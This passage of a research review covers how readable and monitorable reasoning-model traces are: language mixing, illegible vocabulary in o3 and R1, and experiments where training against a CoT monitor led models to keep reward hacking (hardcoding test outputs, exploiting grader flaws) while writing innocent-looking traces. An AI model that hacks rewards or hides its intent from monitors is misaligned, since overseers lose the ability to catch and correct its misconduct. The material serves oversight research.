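Such a check creates a new target for reward hacking. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines models trained with a yes-or-no language check and a reward from a stronger model for good reasoning. The models often used enough of the target language to pass the check but still did much of their reasoning in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's word count would be harder to fool this way because every foreign word lowers the score, though a misleading trace written entirely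 in the target language can still score 1.00.

### Whether forcing one language lowers accuracy

Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed languages most, from writing English words when the question was in Chinese. Its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would explain. This drop is the most direct evidence that mixing helps. But the same restriction raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

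Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words can itself do harm. Many of the switches were to English terms such as "undefined" or "polynomial long division". If such a term is blocked just as a model is about to write it, the model has to continue with different words, and its reasoning may go wrong even if it could have reasoned in Chinese from the start.

Li and colleagues also tested 2,670 individual switches on the examination questions, some made by the model and some forced by the researchers. They compared complete answers with and without a switch at one point in the trace. About 76% of the switches made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 10% did the reverse. The researchers then trained a small classifier to allow or trigger only the switches likely to help. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems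 and 2.9 on the examination questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five splits of the data. Well-placed switches may therefore help a little.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted the script of the trace instead of its language. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models distilled from R1, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the trace had to use the script of the question and much higher when it had to use Latin or Chinese characters. For Hindi questions, forcing Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% over unrestricted reasoning. For English, French and Chinese questions, keeping to the usual script lowered accuracy very little. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing only one.

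A gentler method is to start the trace in the desired language and let the model continue. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six open-weight models in 11 languages. They opened each trace with a sentence in the user's language stating that the model would think in that language. The largest R1-distilled model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned in the requested language on 46.3% of AIME problems when it was only instructed to. Adding the opening sentence raised this to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

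The 32-billion-parameter model lost a third of its AIME accuracy, and the three smaller models in the same series lost between 44% and 52% of theirs. Two models from another developer, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar difference. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy, though they still lose some on hard problems.

Training a model to reason in a language may lower its scores less than forcing it to. Kirouane and Petrocheilos started from models that never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts at Greek questions. After fine-tuning on about 59,000 examples with Greek traces, the best version of their Qwen model scored 76.5, compared with 77.2 for the original. Scores vary enough between seeds to hide a loss of several points, so this doesn't prove that reasoning in Greek has no effect on performance. But it suggests that part of the loss in the other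 experiments comes from making models reason in a language they have had little practice reasoning in.

### Useful strategy or by-product

Li and colleagues call mixing a deliberate strategy that models adopt to reason better. DeepSeek's explanation implies that mixing is a by-product of training mostly on Chinese and English. The two accounts are partly compatible, since training data could make a model reason better in English than in Ukrainian, and outcome rewards could then favor English for that reason. They differ on whether alternating between languages has any benefit beyond letting the model use its stronger one.

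Most of the evidence suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning in the model's stronger language. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 90.6% on the Chinese mathematics problems, where it mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers, and 92.6% on the English versions, where it hardly ever mixed. If mixing itself helped much, the English score should have been lower. On the Chinese examination questions, where the model was better in Chinese than in English, keeping it in Chinese helped. Wang and colleagues' finding that two scripts are no better than one also supports this interpretation.

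The languages that models default to also reflect their training. When Qi and colleagues told the 32-billion-parameter model to reason in French, it nearly always reasoned in English, and when they asked for Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency inside the models using the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and shows which word they would predict. For Hindi questions, Latin script dominated until the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written trace, though this comparison covers only seven levels of difficulty.

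Language mixing is most plausibly strategic when the model switches for a single term. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model writes "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word takes one token where the Chinese alternatives take two, and it is less ambiguous. Such switches could save a little effort, which is consistent with the small gains from the classifier. The model tended to switch entirely to another language when it was stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also found more mixing on harder problems. If a model mixes mostly when it is struggling, mixing could look harmful in a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed traces, and this may be one reason studies disagree. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on logic puzzles in which responses in a single language were more accurate.

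If mixing helps because models reason better in their stronger language, the incentive to mix should weaken as models become equally good at reasoning in many languages. The results in Greek are consistent with this, but they come from one language and a short training run.

### What mixing means for a monitor

Mixing languages does little to hide a trace's content from a monitor that knows both, as in the working-days example. The switched words in Li and colleagues' examples keep their ordinary meanings. DeepSeek relied on this when it had V3 translate R1-Zero's mixed traces for use as training examples. Translation seems to preserve the important content even for languages that models handle less well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model usually answered more accurately when given English translations of Swahili and Telugu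 traces as its own reasoning than when given the originals.

A complete change of language can make monitoring easier. When Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, its trace became readable to an English-speaking developer, though it was no longer in the user's language. Such a trace would still get a 0 on Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale.

Language mixing is a larger obstacle for a filter that searches for English phrases such as "hardcode the answer". It could also matter if a model moved into a language the monitor reads poorly. None of these studies measured how many hacks a monitor misses in mixed traces, so the size of the effect is unknown. Translation would also not help a monitor understand words the model has begun to use in a private sense, or the nonsense text that researchers have found in some of R1's outputs.

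Developers can translate a trace for users after the model has written it. Unlike a language-consistency reward, translation puts no optimization pressure on the trace, and the original remains available to the monitor.

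## Surveys and reports of unreadable reasoning in released models

Some released models have produced reasoning text that translation would not clarify, unlike traces that only mix English and Chinese. Researchers disagree about how common such text is, what purpose it serves for the model and whether outcome training causes it.

### A survey of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the readability of traces from 14 models. Jose tested R1 three times on each of 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. GPT-4o then gave each trace an illegibility score, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow.

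R1-Zero had a mean score of 4.59, R1 had 4.30 and QwQ had 3.78, with higher scores meaning less readable traces. All three often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces but wrote coherent final answers. Claude models were notably easier to read. Traces were less readable on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less readable than smaller ones trained in the same way. If these patterns held generally, monitors would have the most trouble with the hardest tasks and the largest models.

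Jose also tested whether the unreadable text contributed to the answers. He cut traces off when they reached a threshold of illegibility and had the models answer from what remained, and accuracy fell by 53%. He took this as a sign that models were using text that people couldn't follow. But cutting a trace short also removes any sound reasoning after the cut, and it makes the model continue from text unlike what it normally produces. Either effect could lower accuracy even if the unreadable text contributed nothing.

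### The same test with another host

R1 is an open-weight model, so any company with enough hardware can run a copy and sell access to it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several such hosts. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 heavily through the same service, doubted the results. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's traces were long but fluent unless a host had set the model up incorrectly. A faulty copy occasionally produced "token soup", text that looks as if the model had picked tokens almost at random. One trace from Jose's survey contains the words "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot".

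To check, nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's code with the same questions and grader, changing only the company hosting the model, from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
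| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column comes from the files Jose shared. His paper reports that 29.4% of traces had high scores, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from those files. With Novita, no trace scored above 5.

The accuracy figures are some evidence that Targon's copy of R1 was the faulty one, because Novita's copy gave better answers. With about 300 attempts per host, the gain in fully correct answers is small enough to be chance, but the drop of 11.5 percentage points in incorrect answers is less likely to be. Many hosts compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Targon and Novita both appear to have used the same 8-bit format, although Jose had recalled that the hosts with readable traces were the ones serving compressed copies.

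The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least readable. On questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more in Jose's run, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, since choosing questions where one host did badly tends to make the other look better. The best check would have been a comparison with DeepSeek's own copy, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1.

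Jose found that the final answers were coherent, which fits the hosting explanation less well. A faulty copy of the model should garble final answers as well as traces, and nostalgebraist has seen that happen. The answers may have stayed coherent because they are much shorter than traces, which gives the model fewer chances to go wrong.

In a reply to nostalgebraist's post, Jose called the evidence convincing and agreed that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He wrote that he should have compared the accuracy of different hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still thought the QwQ scores depended less on the host, though he wasn't confident. He also defended the evidence that models got some use out of unreadable text, arguing that it could help a model reach an answer even if it was worse than readable reasoning. He had sampled 100 attempts at each of 100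 questions and found very little overall correlation between readability and correctness, though many individual questions showed a positive or negative correlation.

The two mostly agree on this last point. By saying that the nonsense did not help, nostalgebraist meant that it did not help compared with readable reasoning. The repeat did not test whether the nonsense helps compared with stopping early.

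The repeat also weakens the survey's finding about size. In Jose's survey, the smaller models distilled from R1 scored about 3.3, which made R1 look less readable than they were. R1's score of 2.28 in the repeat would make it more readable than the smaller models, unless their scores were also inflated. The repeat did not include R1-Zero or QwQ. DeepSeek's own report of poor readability in R1-Zero doesn't depend on any outside host, but it describes language mixing and gives no examples of random text.

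### What a grader counts as unreadable

Part of the problem was the grading. GPT-4o gave three of the Novita traces a 5. Its stated reasons were repetition, wordiness, unclear phrasing and, in one trace, "complex chemical notation that may confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES", a standard way of writing molecules as strings of characters. A chemist could presumably have followed all three traces. Jose said other readers of his paper had also told him that the grader inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He thought this was a smaller problem than the faulty host.

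In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, Bernick (2026) tried to extend Jose's work but had trouble getting similarly unreadable traces from R1, an open model. The language models used to detect unreadable traces also gave scores that were not very consistent from one grader to another. Features other than nonsense, such as Chinese words that made sense in context, seemed to affect the scores too.

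Bernick also tested whether unreadable text is useful by giving QwQ complete traces rather than shortened ones. QwQ wrote several answers from each trace, and Bernick compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on the question. Traces with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once Bernick accounted for trace length. Length could also explain some of Jose's 53% drop, because a trace that stops early is shorter.

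A single score can therefore reflect several different things:

- random text from a faulty copy of the model
- words from another language, used correctly
- ordinary words with a new meaning
- technical notation or dense notes that an expert could read
- clumsy or repetitive prose

A monitor with the right knowledge can understand foreign words and notation. A grader is most likely to miss an ordinary word used with a new meaning, because the sentence around it may be fluent.

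Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that developers should assess reasoning models partly by how well weaker models can use their traces. This measure suits monitoring because the monitor is often a smaller and cheaper model than the one it watches.

### The strange vocabulary of o3

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" and "vantage illusions parted". Bad hosting cannot explain these strings, because OpenAI runs the model itself. Unlike the garbled tokens in R1's traces, they are made of correctly spelled English words, and the same few recur: "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage", "parted", "illusions" and "disclaim".

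Much of the public evidence comes from tests for scheming that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran with OpenAI. They found some words thousands of times more often in the models' reasoning than in ordinary web text, and "overshadow" about 60,000 times more often. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn at first suspected that OpenAI's examples were highly selected, but later accepted that these words are very common. Outsiders can still read only a small selection of the full passages.

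On one organic chemistry question, nostalgebraist found that R1 reasoned in fluent English throughout. o3's trace for the same question switched between specific statements about the molecule, such as the position of a double bond, and remarks like "But vantage illusions parted." Readers disagree about whether such remarks contributed to the reasoning.

In another test, nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a string of words it often uses until it had worked out what they meant. The model treated the string as a puzzle, counting letters, trying ciphers and looking for synonyms. While doing so, it wrote a 14-word phrase made up of the same words 14 times in a row, but it never connected this phrase to the one in the question. This suggests to nostalgebraist that the repeated words carry little or no meaning for the model.

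Bronson Schoen, an Apollo Research scientist who worked on the scheming tests, doubts that the experiment shows this. OpenAI trains its models to treat the user's message and the model's own reasoning as separate channels, so a model might use a word in its reasoning and still be unable to explain it when a user asks. Schoen agrees that long repetitions of identical text are probably useless, but he is certain that the strange words are useful in some other cases.

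### Explanations for the strange words

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange chains of thought and describes what we would expect to observe if each were at work. Several of these causes could operate at once, or at different stages of training.

| Cause | How the text would arise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Words take on new meanings that help the model reason | Removing them lowers accuracy a great deal |
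| Accidental by-product | Useless words happen to appear in successful attempts | Removing them lowers accuracy slightly or not at all |
| Fresh start | Filler pushes a failed line of reasoning further back in the text | Odd words come in large blocks, and less often when the model has tools |
| Deliberate concealment | The model hides its reasoning from people | Odd words are more common when people are likely to be checking |
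| Random drift | Nothing holds the trace to ordinary language | Penalizing odd words costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned ways of proceeding become active together | Odd words appear on unusual questions and don't increase much over training |

**Accidental by-products.** 1a3orn compares a model that picks up useless words from successful attempts to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then always wears them. In a comment on the post, Schoen quotes Meta's report on its Code World Model, which describes this process. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later, when some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them, especially on software engineering tasks.

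Before his survey appeared, Jose wrote there in favor of a version of this account in which the words help indirectly, perhaps because each one gives the model another pass through its layers, regardless of what the word means. If so, removing the words would lower accuracy a little. Schoen strongly agreed.

The words might instead be a private shorthand that saves effort by carrying meanings outsiders don't know. For example, 1a3orn cites o3's use of "watchers" for the people who may be reading its trace. A reader can still work out that meaning, but a trace with many such words would be hard to follow.

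1a3orn later looked for this kind of compression in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers rewarded shorter traces. On puzzles about the order of events, the model began to drop verbs and spaces and shorten the animal names as the trace went on. But the abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the words written out. One trace also contained a Chinese typing error of the kind people make when they choose the wrong character for a sound on a phonetic keyboard. The model doesn't type, so it must have picked up the error from human text. This suggests that V3.2 was imitating hurried human notes in its training data, and that some traces look stranger than they are because readers don't expect that style.

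In one trace, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then continued the task. 1a3orn suggests that filler like this could help a model escape a repetitive line of reasoning by putting distance between the old text and the new. If it did, attempts containing filler would succeed slightly more often on long problems, and training would reinforce the filler.

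1a3orn finds it implausible that models write unreadable traces to hide their reasoning, unless training has penalized the content of traces. Word counts are also evidence against this explanation. o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary text does when it worked on science questions, but less often, at 6,943 times, in alignment tests, where it had more reason to expect that people would check its reasoning.

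Schoen mainly argues that outcome training changes the meanings of words unless developers act to prevent it. He compares the result to the notes on his phone, written in a shorthand that developed over time and that nobody else could read. He doesn't claim that models invent a new language, and he thinks developers could probably prevent the drift with little effort. He also objects to explaining each case by a separate fault in training, because such explanations come only after the fact. They would not have predicted, for example, that non-Latin script would make up 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

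The typology uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean a random walk that doesn't benefit the model. 1a3orn doubts that this is the full explanation, because penalizing unusual language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek's test of its language reward is only weak evidence of such a reduction.

**Faults in training.** According to nostalgebraist, the unusual words in o3's reasoning are verbal reflexes that the model learned too well and uses indiscriminately. OpenAI's models show similar habits in their final answers, such as o3's odd typography. Other developers' models, including some that are more capable than o3, write much closer to ordinary English. On this view, hard tasks only loosely constrain the style of a trace, and details of the training setup determine the rest. Similarly, 1a3orn sees o3's repetitions as a weakness that better training would have removed, improving both readability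 and performance.

The predictions in the table are hard to test on o3 because outsiders cannot edit its reasoning. Anyone can run R1 or QwQ, remove words from a trace, and let the model continue. For o3, Jose's and Bernick's experiments are the nearest substitutes. Schoen mentions another result from Jose's survey, that paraphrasing the unreadable sections sometimes restored performance. This would mean that the useful part of those sections could be put into ordinary words. But if the traces came from a faulty host, the result is weak evidence about text that training produced.

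### Checkpoints from before o3's safety training

Earlier versions of o3 offer better evidence than the finished model. OpenAI first trained o3 with reinforcement learning to make it more capable, then gave it safety training that included fine-tuning on example traces. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints from part of this first stage, before any safety training. They mainly studied how the model reasons about graders and overseers, but they also tracked its vocabulary.

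Early in this stage, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". It used them more as training went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the task, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring the model. The model also came to use "Redwood", presumably from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Across the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya focused on, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

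Finding these changes took extensive manual review, because a word like "scoreboard" doesn't stand out the way "disclaim disclaim" does. A monitor that interprets "scoreboard" literally might miss that the model is reasoning about its grader. The five tests were all designed to look for deception and similar misconduct, which gave the model unusual reason to think about oversight, so the counts may not apply to ordinary work. The change in meaning during training is still good evidence for Schoen's claim about drift.

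Schoen had assumed that the repeated strings came from the capabilities stage, but they were far less common in the earlier checkpoints, and he now attributes the worst of them to safety training. Other oddities were already present late in the capabilities stage. In excerpts from that period, the model calls itself "Myself" and writes that overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation".

If Schoen is right, fine-tuning on example traces made o3's reasoning less readable, which surprised both him and nostalgebraist. Schoen infers this by comparing one model before and after a training stage that may have changed several things at once. OpenAI has also released only a few complete traces from these checkpoints. Schoen says the comparison doesn't prove that such fine-tuning must harm readability.

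The result partly supports both sides. The long repetitions, which nostalgebraist had called useless, do not seem to come from the pressure to solve hard problems, but the shifts in meaning do appear during outcome training, as Schoen had argued. Nostalgebraist still finds the early o3 traces harder to read than those of any other model, including R1-Zero, and so still considers o3 an exception.

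### Why Claude's traces are readable

Claude is the main counterexample to the idea that outcome training makes traces unreadable. Anthropic's interface sometimes shows a summary instead of the trace, but this can explain only a little of why Claude's traces look more readable than other models'. According to Anthropic's system cards, the interface summarizes only especially long traces from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about 5% of the total, and shows the rest unedited. However, unreadable text might be most likely in those long traces.

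One explanation is that a model keeps writing readable English if it starts out that way. Anthropic has said that it rewarded traces directly in earlier Claude models but stopped with the Claude 4.5 generation. The newer models were still fine-tuned on traces from older ones before reinforcement learning. If outcome training always made traces unreadable unless unreadability was penalized, nostalgebraist argues, the newer models should have become harder to read than their predecessors, but they did not. Starting with readable traces may therefore be enough to keep them readable, which is theoretically possible when readable traces succeed as often as unreadable ones.

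Schoen's explanation is that training has shaped the traces of every Claude model. Rewarding friendly, readable answers can make the traces friendlier and more readable too, and a model trained on its predecessors' traces inherits the effects of any earlier pressure on them. Anthropic has also accidentally exposed traces to the reward, in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. If Schoen is right, no Claude model shows how outcome training affects traces without these other influences.

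In reply, nostalgebraist points out that the grader in these accidents saw the traces but had no instructions for judging them. It isn't obvious that this would improve readability more than OpenAI's deliberate fine-tuning of o3 on example traces, which seems to have made its reasoning less readable. Schoen considers the two cases too different to compare, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, while a grader that scores pleasant text higher can reward a model for leaving things out.

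Evidence from June 2026 suggests that Claude's reasoning is not always readable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A passage of the card quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training and found illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few of the training environments. The model used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and usually returned to normal prose shortly before it used a tool or answered a person.

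The sample in the card seems to come from a game of solitaire. It is a string of card symbols, arrows and skulls, with an occasional "verdammt" (German for "damn") or a long scream in capitals. Much of it looks like notes about which card can move where, and someone who knew the game could probably work out parts of it. The blog post calls it compression rather than a language.

A Claude model wrote this passage even though its predecessors' traces were readable, which is evidence that a readable start is not always enough to keep reasoning readable. But the problem occurred only in long attempts in a few environments, suggesting that drift depends heavily on the task. Drift may have been greatest where the model wrote for a long time without having to communicate with anyone.

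Readable traces may not be more honest. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* argues that o3's strange text is in some ways reassuring, because it probably contains the information a monitor needs and a trained reader can find it. If a model's training discouraged certain kinds of reasoning, its tidy trace might omit the most important part.

### What finished models cannot show

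The same trace can support either side, depending on what one assumes about the training. Schoen first cited Jose's scores for R1 as evidence that outcome training makes traces unreadable. When nostalgebraist argued that R1's traces are readable, Schoen answered that DeepSeek had taken steps to make them so. He gives the same answer for Gemini and Grok, where outsiders don't know what pressure the developers applied. Nostalgebraist argues that no observation of a released model could then count against Schoen's view, and suggests that, if so, both sides should stop drawing conclusions from such observations.

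Schoen has a partial answer in R1-Zero, the well-known model that comes closest to showing the effects of outcome training alone, but the evidence about it is also weak. In Jose's survey, it scored only slightly worse than R1 (4.59 against 4.30), although DeepSeek had worked hard to make R1 readable. Either that work had little effect, or something else, such as hosting or grading, determined much of both scores.

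Released models are also not independent of each other, because developers often train a new model on traces from an earlier one before reinforcement learning begins. The words "marinade" and "illusions" appear in published traces of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 1a3orn suspects that the later models inherited them. If so, the three models are closer to one observation than to three. The same applies to a series of readable Claude models.

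Researchers could get better evidence by training the same starting model more than once and changing only the pressure on its trace, which is feasible with small open-weight models. For frontier models, developers could publish traces from successive checkpoints and a record of every training stage that affected the trace. Months of argument over the finished o3 model had not settled where the repeated strings came from, but Schoen changed position on the question because of the o3 checkpoints.

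## Experiments that penalize suspicious reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalized for suspicious reasoning can keep misbehaving but stop revealing its intent in the trace. Later papers, including one by Zhou and Tao, build on this finding. Several groups have since run similar experiments on open-weight models. They can train the same model with and without the penalty, then count hacks using checks that don't affect the reward.

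### Three tasks with flawed graders

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks. Each task's grader had a flaw that let a model earn full reward without doing the task.

- In programming, the model wrote short Python functions and saw two of the three tests for each. The reward depended only on those two, so code that stored their expected results did as well as a real solution.
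- In mathematics, the model answered hard problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the model translated statements from ordinary language. The grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a trivially true statement unrelated to the original also passed.

The researchers made the first two flaws easy to find. They fine-tuned the programming model on examples of hacked code that included no reasoning, and they hinted to the mathematics model that negative answers would earn more reward. The experiments therefore show what happens to traces once a model hacks, but provide little evidence about how often models discover hacks unaided.

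A second Qwen2.5 model, the monitor, read the problem and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the first model meant to hack. Some runs used the task reward alone. Others added a monitor reward, which was higher when the monitor found nothing suspicious, so the two rewards conflicted in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense. For comparison, a third set of runs used a "true" reward that hacks were not supposed to earn, such as one for passing all three tests.

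The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps, from three runs per reward in programming and mathematics and two in Lean. The last column is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, which equals 100% minus the hacking rate.

| Task | Reward | Attempts that hacked | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
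| Programming | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Programming | True | 7.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Mathematics | Task | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics | True | 2.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Lean | Task | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | True | 7.2% | 78.7% | 92.8% |

In programming, the monitor reward reduced hacking, and the share of solutions that passed all three tests rose from 3.3% to 25.4%. But the monitor became nearly useless, about as accurate as one that never raises an alarm. The number of hacks it missed rose from at most 8 to at least 43 per 100 attempts.

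The penalty made the programming model hack less for about the first 400 training steps. Then the model learned to write traces that satisfied the monitor, and it returned to hacking.

A trace that passed the monitor earned 1 point and a flagged trace lost 1 point, so passing the monitor was worth 2 points, compared with 1 for passing the visible tests. The model trained with the monitor reward passed the visible tests in 97% of attempts, and the model trained on the true reward passed them in 85%. If the monitor flagged neither, hacking would therefore earn only about 0.12 points more on average than honest work.

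In mathematics and Lean, the monitor reward slowed the spread of hacking but did not prevent it. The Lean models ended up hacking more with the monitor reward than without it. False alarms may have contributed. When the Lean models trained on the true reward, the monitor falsely flagged at least 14% of all their attempts, so a penalty would also have punished a good deal of honest reasoning.

The misleading traces were easy to read. Anwar and colleagues had a language model grade the final traces on Emmons and colleagues' scales, and every group scored at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility. Adding the monitor reward raised the coverage score from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics. In programming, runs with the monitor reward also produced the longest traces. A developer who judged traces by clarity and detail would therefore have preferred the ones that hid the hack.

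Anwar and colleagues found similar results on the programming task with three other models: a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. All three ended up hacking with or without the monitor reward. Adding a reward for traces that were informative about the answer largely prevented the hacking. Replacing the monitor with a Llama model made little difference in programming.

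### Misleading traces without a monitor reward

In mathematics and Lean, the monitor failed even when its verdict had no effect on the reward. The traces read like real attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the answers exploited the flaw. Anwar and colleagues conclude that it is too narrow to think of obfuscation only as a response to pressure from a monitor.

A model could produce such traces without learning to hide anything. Writing a negative number takes no planning, so training could change the answer while the trace worked through the mathematics as before. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* similarly reports that open models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their traces described actually solving the problem, possibly because the penalty discouraged changes to the long trace more than it discouraged a small change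 in the final answer. Yan and Hewitt also saw models reason about staying within a word limit and then write up to three times that limit.

A repeat of the Lean experiment with Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, suggests that the traces themselves also changed. When Gemma was trained on the task reward alone, hacking rose from 5.6% to 83.2% and monitor accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. At the start, false alarms made up at least a fifth of all attempts. By the end, the monitor was about as accurate as if it had never flagged anything. Gemma's traces had apparently come to look less suspicious, although the reward did not depend on how they looked.

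Adding the monitor reward made the monitor less effective. Gemma's hacking rate reached 97.6%, and monitor accuracy fell to 1.9%. In the Qwen mathematics runs, the monitor caught about a third of hacks under the task reward alone, but only 3% to 7% with both rewards.

The contrast in programming is harder to interpret. The monitor recognized nearly all the hacks under the task reward alone, but this doesn't mean the model openly described them. Those traces scored only 0.8 out of 4 for coverage, and the monitor was instructed to treat the lack of a general solution as a sign of hacking. It may have flagged the traces because they contained so little.

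Monitor accuracy also depends on how often a model hacks and how well it does the task, both of which differ between runs. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for task accuracy and found that training against a monitor still reduced monitorability, according to Zhou and Tao. This makes it less likely that the drop is only a side effect of models becoming better or worse at the task.

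### When leaving out reasoning lowers accuracy

The models lost little by hiding their hacks in these experiments because the hacks needed no written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also tested a task in which the model needed to reason in its trace. The model had to solve simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and it earned extra reward when the monitor, which read only the trace, predicted that the answer would be wrong. The best strategy was therefore to get the right answer while hiding the method from the monitor.

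A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nearly all the equations when only correct answers earned reward, and its responses averaged about 150 tokens. With the extra reward, the monitor eventually rejected almost every trace. The model had learned to skip steps, and its responses shrank to about 100 tokens. But it often made mistakes in the steps it left out, and accuracy fell to almost 60%.

The 7-billion-parameter model avoided this trade-off, fooling the monitor almost completely while still doing well on the equations. When the researchers told the monitor to expect missing steps, training took much longer, but the model eventually fooled it in 90% of cases.

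These results support the argument that misconduct is easier to monitor when it requires written reasoning. They also show how monitoring can become less effective as models improve, because the larger model could do more of the reasoning without writing it down. The comparison covers only two sizes of one model, and it excludes runs that broke the required format, because some models learned to put reasoning outside the section that the monitor read.

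### What internal activations reveal

A model's internal activations might reveal a hack that its trace no longer shows. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a property from those activations. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) describes such a test on open models trained with a combined task and monitor reward.

The study used two environments. One consisted of short Python exercises that the model could solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, the model could earn the task reward only by hacking. In both, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to hack.

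The inequality for the coding example would predict the obfuscation in Largest Island. Honest work earns no reward in that task, so a penalty can favor honesty only if the average penalty for a silent hack exceeds the whole reward for hacking. Developers could avoid this by removing impossible tasks from training, if they can identify them. The Python result is more worrying because models hid their hacks even though an honest solution existed.

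Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the activations, still detected a large share of the hacks after the models had learned to fool the monitor. The probes read activations within the trace, so those activations contained information about the hack even when the words didn't express it. Hacking also made the activations in the trace less closely related to those in the answer.

High recall is not enough if a probe also raises many false alarms. Probes may also depend on text that an obfuscated trace leaves out. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for three other behaviors: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), flattery and bias. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

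Removing text that revealed the behavior lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the original test, and the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. The two studies examined different kinds of misconduct, and a specific plan to exploit a test may leave a stronger internal signal than a general bias. But the second study is a good reason not to assume that probes will work wherever trace monitors fail.

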